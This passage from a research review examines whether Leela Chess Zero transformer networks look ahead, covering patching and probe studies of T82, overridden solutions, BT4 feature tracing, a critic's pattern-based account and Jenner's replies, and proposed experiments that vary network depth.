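|---|---|---|
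| Second (opponent) | No significant direct effect | High accuracy |
| Third (player) | 1.88 at layer 10, in Jenner's puzzles | 92%, in Jenner's puzzles |
| Fourth (opponent) | No significant direct effect | Less accurate than for the fifth move |
| Fifth (player) | From barely visible to strong, depending on the position | Less accurate than for the third move |
| Seventh (player) | Small, but visible in most groups of puzzles | Only slightly better than on a random network |

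The signal gets weaker with each further move by the player, and the seventh move seems close to the limit. By contrast, patching the squares of the opponent's moves hardly changes the output, even though probes can find those moves. The network may use them indirectly, or it may represent them without using them much.

The seventh-move result is also less secure because Cruz had to loosen the selection criteria to find enough puzzles. The small network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, the opponent's reply no longer had to be nearly forced, and Leela only had to find the first three moves of the line. Some of the weakness at the seventh move may therefore come from lines that are less forced or that Leela would not have continued correctly.

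The effect also depends on the position. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. A future move matters most when the two moves before it land on the same square, as when the opponent takes a sacrificed piece and the player then moves somewhere else. It matters less when all three moves land on different squares, and least when the player moves to the square where the opponent has just landed, as in a recapture. This order holds for the third and fifth moves and roughly for the seventh.

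L12H12 also plays a larger part in puzzles that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, does more in the others. L12H12 was the most important head in three-move puzzles where the opponent takes the piece that has just moved, and patching it there lowered the log odds by 0.73. No single head stood out in puzzles where all three moves land on different squares. Studying only one kind of puzzle would therefore give a misleading picture of where the network looks ahead.

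For some patterns, L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's, and more weakly from the seventh's. Information about the fifth move can thus reach the current decision in the same layer as information about the third, which doesn't fit a simple account where each layer adds one more move of lookahead.

Information about the fifth move may also reach the first move's square in two steps, which would take two layers in sequence. In some puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the third's, and L13H3, a head in the next layer, carries information from the third's to the first's. Cruz didn't test whether the network uses the two heads together in this way.

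### Two lines at once

To find out whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. He also required a clear continuation after each and different landing squares for the first and third moves of both lines, and he excluded mates. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met the conditions.

Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other line. Attention head L12H12 carried information about each line's third move back to that line's first move, with little mixing between the two lines. The network can therefore work on both lines in the same layers, without needing extra depth.

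This shows that future moves in both lines affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the score of one leading move raises the probability of the other. The groups that Cruz plots are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each.

### Winning moves that the last layers override

The layer-by-layer readouts also show that in some puzzles the network favors the correct move in earlier layers but plays a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calls these forgotten puzzles. In one, the winning move is a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability is 88.0% after layer 10, 86.9% after layer 12 and 61.0% after layer 13, but 12.1% in the final output, and the network plays a safer rook check instead. Yet the network's value output, which estimates the chance of winning, is 97.9% after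 the sacrifice and 0.8% after the check.

On 10,000 Lichess puzzles, the full network solves 88.6% and fails about 1,140. The paper plots the number of forgotten puzzles but doesn't state it. Its other figures imply about 450, or 40% of the failures. Among harder puzzles, chosen much as Jenner's were, 8,648 were forgotten and 23,601 were solved.

These counts may overstate how often the network has worked out the answer. A puzzle counts as forgotten if any earlier readout gets it right, which gives the network many chances to be right. In the harder set, 77.9% of the correct moves are captures and 76.9% are checks, and some early layers favour such moves whether or not they work.

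The researchers therefore repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, and a probe found it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Cutting the same link in L12H12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of cases. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the attention step of layer 14, so only the last step of that layer displaced it. The network seems to look ahead in many of these puzzles, though the averages can't show that lookahead produced the correct move in each one.

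The last layers seem to override these moves partly because they favour safe play. In 68.3% of the harder forgotten puzzles, the network chose a quiet move (neither a capture nor a check). To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the activations after layer 13 so that the output put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the harder forgotten puzzles and raised the share of the 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%.

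The shift favours riskier moves in general, and most of the forgotten puzzles have risky solutions. Some may have been recovered for that reason, which makes the recovery rate less conclusive. With the shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, but it failed 129 that it had previously solved.

When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target did not favor the safer moves. The researchers suggest that the network learned a preference for safety that suits most positions and applies it in the rare ones where it is wrong.

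These failures weaken the idea that the number of layers sets the limit on what the network can solve by looking ahead. In many forgotten puzzles, the network favoured the correct move after 14 layers, and the fifteenth layer made it favour a wrong one. Overall, though, the fifteenth layer raises playing strength by about 600 Elo points. The puzzles that no layer solved are more likely to need more layers, but shifting the activations solved a third of them without adding layers.

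### Late layers and the depth that lookahead needs

Lookahead may not need 13 layers, even though L12H12 is in the thirteenth. This network had 15 layers, and training did not reward finishing early, so L12H12's step could have formed in any layer where it worked. A shallower network might learn the same step in an earlier layer, or do without it.

Readouts from a deep network's earlier layers also greatly underestimate how well a network with only that many layers can learn to play. After eight layers, this network's readout plays at 1028 Elo. Monroe and Chalmers' eight-layer CF-6M, a much smaller network, reached 2105 on a roughly comparable scale.

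The late position of L12H12 may still reflect a need for serial computation. Before the network can use the rook move to h4 in the knight puzzle, it has to represent that the pawn's capture on g6 opens the h-file and that the black king then has no escape. Those steps could take several layers, but the experiments don't trace them one by one. Some earlier layers may also do work unrelated to this line, or repeat work that fewer layers could do.

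The interventions also do not measure the minimum number of layers needed for lookahead. Patching square h4 at layer 10 shows that the network uses information stored there at that layer, but not whether it could have used the same information five layers earlier. To find that minimum, researchers would have to train the same design at several depths, with the same data and enough width, and repeat the patching tests on each network. None of the three studies trained such a series.

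## Whether larger Leela Chess Zero networks look further ahead

Leela's developers have released transformers of several sizes, so a larger one might look further ahead than the network in the lookahead studies. Of the larger networks, BT4 has had the most detailed internal study. It solves most forced mates in five, and in a few positions it uses information about its own next move. But both networks have 15 layers, so comparing them can show what extra width and different training do, but not what extra layers do.

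### Leela networks used in research

Jenner and colleagues, Cruz and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* all studied the network T82. The table puts it beside other networks from the Leela project and its developers:

| Network | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Parameters | Use in research on lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Demon 2 | Convolutional | – | – | 0.39 million | Filtering puzzles |
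| CF-6M | 8 | 256 | 8 | 6 million | – |
| BT1 | 12 | 1,024 | – | 92 million | – |
| BT2 | 15 | 768 | – | 82 million | – |
| T82 | 15 | 768 | 24 | 95 or 109 million | Patching, probes, layer readouts |
| BT3 | 15 | 768 | – | 105.5 million | – |
| BT4 | 15 | 1,024 | 32 | 191.3 million | Feature tracing |
| CF-240M | 15 | 1,024 | 32 | 243 million | Attention maps |

The two figures for T82 come from different counts, and Jenner's group produced the higher one. BT4 is a third wider than T82 and has roughly twice as many parameters. CF-240M has the same number of layers and heads as BT4 but encodes positions differently, so results for one may not hold for the other.

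BT1 is the only large transformer here with a different depth. It also has fewer attention heads than BT2 and an older position encoding, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of depth. BT3 and BT4 would make a better test of width, because both have 15 layers and come from the same line of development.

### BT4 on longer mates

BT4 becomes less reliable as forced mates get longer. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested it without search on 20,000 Lichess puzzles for each length from mate in one to mate in four, and on 5,000 mate-in-five puzzles.

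They don't say whether BT4 had to find the whole line or only the first move. If it had to find the whole line, part of the decline is automatic. Once BT4 has found the first move of a mate in five, the position after the reply is a mate in four. Suppose that this position is about as hard as an ordinary mate-in-four puzzle. If $A_n$ is the share of mates in $n$ that BT4 solves, it finds the first move with probability

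$$p_n = \frac{A_n}{A_{n-1}}$$

| | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| First move found, on this assumption | 99.6% | 97.4% | 91.8% | 87.2% | 91.1% |

On either reading, BT4 doesn't suddenly fail at any particular mate length. A mate in five ends on the ninth move, counting both sides, whereas Cruz found that the lookahead signal in T82 had almost vanished by the seventh. BT4 might look further ahead than T82, but it could also start a long mate correctly without looking ahead to the end, because many such mates begin with a natural check and BT4 can recalculate after every reply. T82 has no published scores on the same puzzles, so these results don't show which network looks further ahead.

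### Tracing future moves through BT4

One activation in a network often mixes several pieces of information. To separate them, Lin and colleagues trained simpler replacements for the two parts of each layer. A transcoder replaces the part that processes each square separately. It has 16,384 features but activates only 30 of them on any square:

$$z = \text{Top-}30(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D$$

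Here $x$ is the input, $z$ the feature activations and $\hat{y}$ the reconstructed output. For attention, the group trained similar features that each pass a single number between squares, so researchers can see where the information came from.

They then removed one feature's contribution at a time from the original network and measured how much the probability of a move changed. They kept the features with the largest effects and linked two of them if removing the earlier one substantially changed the later one. The resulting map of the computation behind a move is incomplete, because the replacements capture only somewhat more than 60% of the variation in some layers' outputs. The attention in the middle layers is the hardest to reproduce.

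One of their maps covers the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner's group used as an example. BT4 represents both the black pawn's defence of g6 and, in a group of features on h4, the rook's coming attack. Features such as one in layer 14, the last layer, carry this information from h4 to g6. In T82, the attention head L12H12 makes the same connection two layers earlier. BT4's extra width therefore doesn't seem to let it finish this step sooner, although one position is weak evidence.

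In another position, the opponent threatens mate on h7. A feature in layer 13 marks that a knight can defend the square, and a feature in layer 14 passes this to the square where the knight should move. In a third position, BT4 gives a 42.7% probability to a knight sacrifice that the group's annotator, rated above 2100, might miss. The map for this position includes a later queen check and a plausible reply by Black.

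These examples reach only two or three moves into the line. Lin's group picked them individually and did not repeat Jenner's patching test on thousands of puzzles, so there is no average effect for BT4 to compare with T82's.

Across many positions, the group compared the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's two leading moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7.1%, against 0.2% for random features. In positions where BT4 was confident, removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8%. BT4 seems to assess its candidate moves in parallel, which takes width rather than extra layers. Some of this separation is expected because the output layers score each move from the squares where it starts and ends. The measurements also don't show how far ahead BT4 looks when it assesses either move.

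BT4 can also miss a win that needs almost no lookahead. In the group's main example, White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's g2 pawn, which is irrelevant to the mate, raises the queen move to 91.7%. The group traced the error to features that put too much weight on defence. This resembles the overridden solutions in T82.

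### Patterns that span several moves

A critic of the lookahead interpretation argues that Leela may have learned to recognise multi-move patterns. Such a pattern includes conditions on later moves, for example that a rook will be able to reach a certain square. That square would then be important in a patching test even if the network never worked through the moves in order. According to the critic, an algorithm also works on unusual positions, whereas a network that stores patterns has to be trained on many versions of each one to identify exactly when it applies.

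The critic tested this on chess compositions, which are problems designed to be hard to guess and rarely resemble positions from games. The critic took 193,704 problems from the website of a German composition society, removed those with invented rules, and checked the rest with Stockfish. Of the 54,424 that remained, 1,895 had exactly one winning move, and 1,274 of these were mates in fewer than ten moves.

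Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the puzzles. If it had seen the mate, its value output should have put White's chance of winning close to 100%. Yet its average estimate was about 40% for the mates it solved and 30% for those it missed, whatever their length. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what the critic expected from lookahead, probably because composers give short problems more surprising first moves.

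Leela's uncertainty about a mate in eight is unsurprising if it looks only two or three moves ahead. Its uncertainty about short mates is stronger evidence for the critic, because patching found lookahead at those distances. Leela may have seen the mate in a minority of puzzles without this showing in the averages, but the full distributions for solved and unsolved puzzles were also similar.

The test provides less evidence about ordinary play. BT4's results got worse with length on Lichess mates but better on compositions. The two tests differ in the kind of puzzle and possibly in scoring, so how a network's accuracy changes with distance depends heavily on the source and purpose of the puzzles.

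### Jenner's replies

Erik Jenner, who led the original study, replied that the compositions are probably so hard that Leela often picks the first move because it looks natural, without finding the continuation that makes it work. His group had filtered its puzzles with a weaker network to avoid this. The critic had considered such a filter but expected people to object that it would select positions that are hard for neural networks in general.

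Jenner agrees that lookahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns, but he disagrees that the test ruled out a larger role. The critic also accepts that Leela could combine pattern recognition with occasional lookahead.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about terms. If a stored pattern leads the network to represent a rook's later move to h4 and use it to choose the present move, that is lookahead in the sense of Jenner's paper, but not search in the critic's sense, which requires deliberately comparing outcomes. The patching results are good evidence of lookahead but provide little evidence either way about search.

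In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan asked about positions with two ways to force mate, and Jenner described an unpublished test of Leela's evaluation. Interfering with one winning move left the evaluation high. Interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined, as if either move were enough to keep it high. This suggests that the value output can depend on future moves, contrary to the impression from the compositions, but Jenner's group tried the test on only a few puzzles.

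Jenner also told Filan that the effects in the published study were large but inconsistent, with some puzzles showing no effect. He guessed that lookahead always happens to some extent but matters less when simpler rules are enough to choose the move.

He also pointed out that removing a probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play worse, but so do random changes of similar size. His group had no way to edit the activations to make Leela switch to a specific alternative move. Researchers can do this in Sokoban, so the evidence that a network follows the future moves it represents is stronger there than in chess.

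### What each account predicts about size

The critic's argument implies that a network that learned a real search algorithm should need less stored knowledge, so at some point in training it should discard many patterns and replace them with a general procedure. Small networks on toy tasks sometimes make such a switch, which researchers call grokking. The critic doubts that Leela makes this switch. Jenner sees no reason to expect a sharp turning point, because a network could replace stored answers with computation gradually.

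For size, the two accounts differ most clearly if lookahead proceeds one move at a time. Suppose that a network with $L$ layers needs $L_0$ of them to read the board and score its moves, and $k$ for each move of lookahead. The furthest it can look is then

$$D = \frac{L - L_0}{k}$$

Width doesn't appear in this formula. A wider network could follow more lines or make fewer mistakes, but it could not look further.

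| Change | Mainly stored patterns | Mainly step-by-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| More width, same layers | More combinations found, long ones included | More lines at once, same maximum distance |
| More layers, same width | Gains mostly from the added parameters | Later moves start to affect the choice |
| More varied training games | Steady gains as rare patterns are covered | Small gains once training has found the procedure |
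| One kind of combination left out of training | Usually missed | Often found anyway |

Real networks may not fit either column. In T82, information about the third and fifth moves can reach the first move's square in the same layer, so $k$ is not a fixed number of layers per move. A network might also join short sequences into longer ones, as the transformers trained on graphs do, and each extra layer could then add much more distance.

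A decline with distance is consistent with both accounts. Stepwise lookahead should weaken as it runs out of layers, and stored patterns should fail more often on long combinations because each one is rarer in training.

### Comparisons between sizes so far

Comparing BT4 with T82 could test the prediction about width, but nobody has reported the same measurements on both. The BT4 results fit either column of the table.

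Monroe and Chalmers provide the widest range of network sizes, but CF-240M differs from CF-6M in depth, width and training data at once, so both accounts predict its higher scores. CF-240M solves 93.5% of puzzles in a single pass and 97.6% when it evaluates the position after every legal move. Even the larger network therefore misses some wins in a single pass that it recognises one move later. T82 has the same weakness. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that in 97.0% of the harder puzzles whose solution T82's last layers override, its value output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it plays.

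Monroe and Chalmers also describe what they call long-term planning. In a famous game, Nigel Short walked his king across a crowded board to help give mate, and CF-240M chooses the right king move at each turn. But the network chooses each move separately, so it could play the whole walk without representing more than the next step.

In Leela networks of different sizes, one kind of attention head links a square to the pieces that can move there, and it always appears in the second half of the layers. This suggests that a deeper network may spread similar work over more layers. If the computation before this head needed a fixed number of layers, the head should appear at about the same layer in every network, which would be relatively earlier in deeper ones. If lookahead heads behave in the same way, a shallower network could have a counterpart of L12H12 in an earlier layer. The comparison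 is indirect, though, because the first kind of head concerns moves available in the present position.

The DeepMind networks with a fixed number of parameters are the best evidence that the number of layers matters for chess, but nobody looked for representations of future moves inside them.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that several Leela networks override correct solutions, but it tests the cause only in T82. In the harder set of these puzzles, 45.6% of the solutions end in mate, and about half of those are mates in two, so looking further ahead would not help with them.

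### An experiment that varies only depth

None of these studies varies only the number of layers and then measures lookahead. A first step would be to repeat Jenner's patching test on existing networks. Comparing BT3 and BT4 would give a fair idea of the effect of width. BT1 has only 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, so it can't have a head at L12H12. If it shows the same effect at the third move's square, 12 layers are enough for that much lookahead. If it doesn't, the reason could be its older design rather than its depth.

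A proper test needs networks trained for the purpose. One series could have 4, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30 layers at a width of 768, with every network trained on the same games and several training runs at each depth. A second series would keep 15 layers and vary the width. Since deeper networks in the first series would also have more parameters, a third series would make the deeper networks narrower to keep the parameter count constant. The smaller networks would be practical to train, as Monroe and Chalmers trained CF-6M on a single graphics processor.

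Jenner's puzzle set suits T82 because it includes only puzzles that T82 solved. To compare network sizes, researchers should instead use a search engine to select positions where both sides have one clearly best move for at least nine moves. They should test every network on the same positions and analyse failures too, since a network may look ahead correctly and then play a different move.

They would then patch the landing squares of the third, fifth, seventh and ninth moves in every layer, and train probes on each network and on a copy with random weights. The important heads will be in different places in different networks, so they have to be found separately in each one. If the number of layers limits lookahead, the furthest move at which patching has a clear effect should get later as layers are added and change little with width. If it gets later by about as much with added width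 as with added layers, storage or ease of training is a better explanation.

Researchers could use the same networks to test the critic's claim about patterns. They would train a second copy of each network on games without one kind of combination, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a file for a rook mate, and then test both copies on that combination. If a network works out consequences, the copy trained without the combination should still find it in many positions, and the deeper of these copies should find it more often if the ability depends on serial steps. The critic also suggested fine-tuning Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to reach mate. Jenner expected Leela to learn these faster than a new network would, but mostly because its existing patterns would help. Leaving out a combination during training would therefore give a clearer answer.
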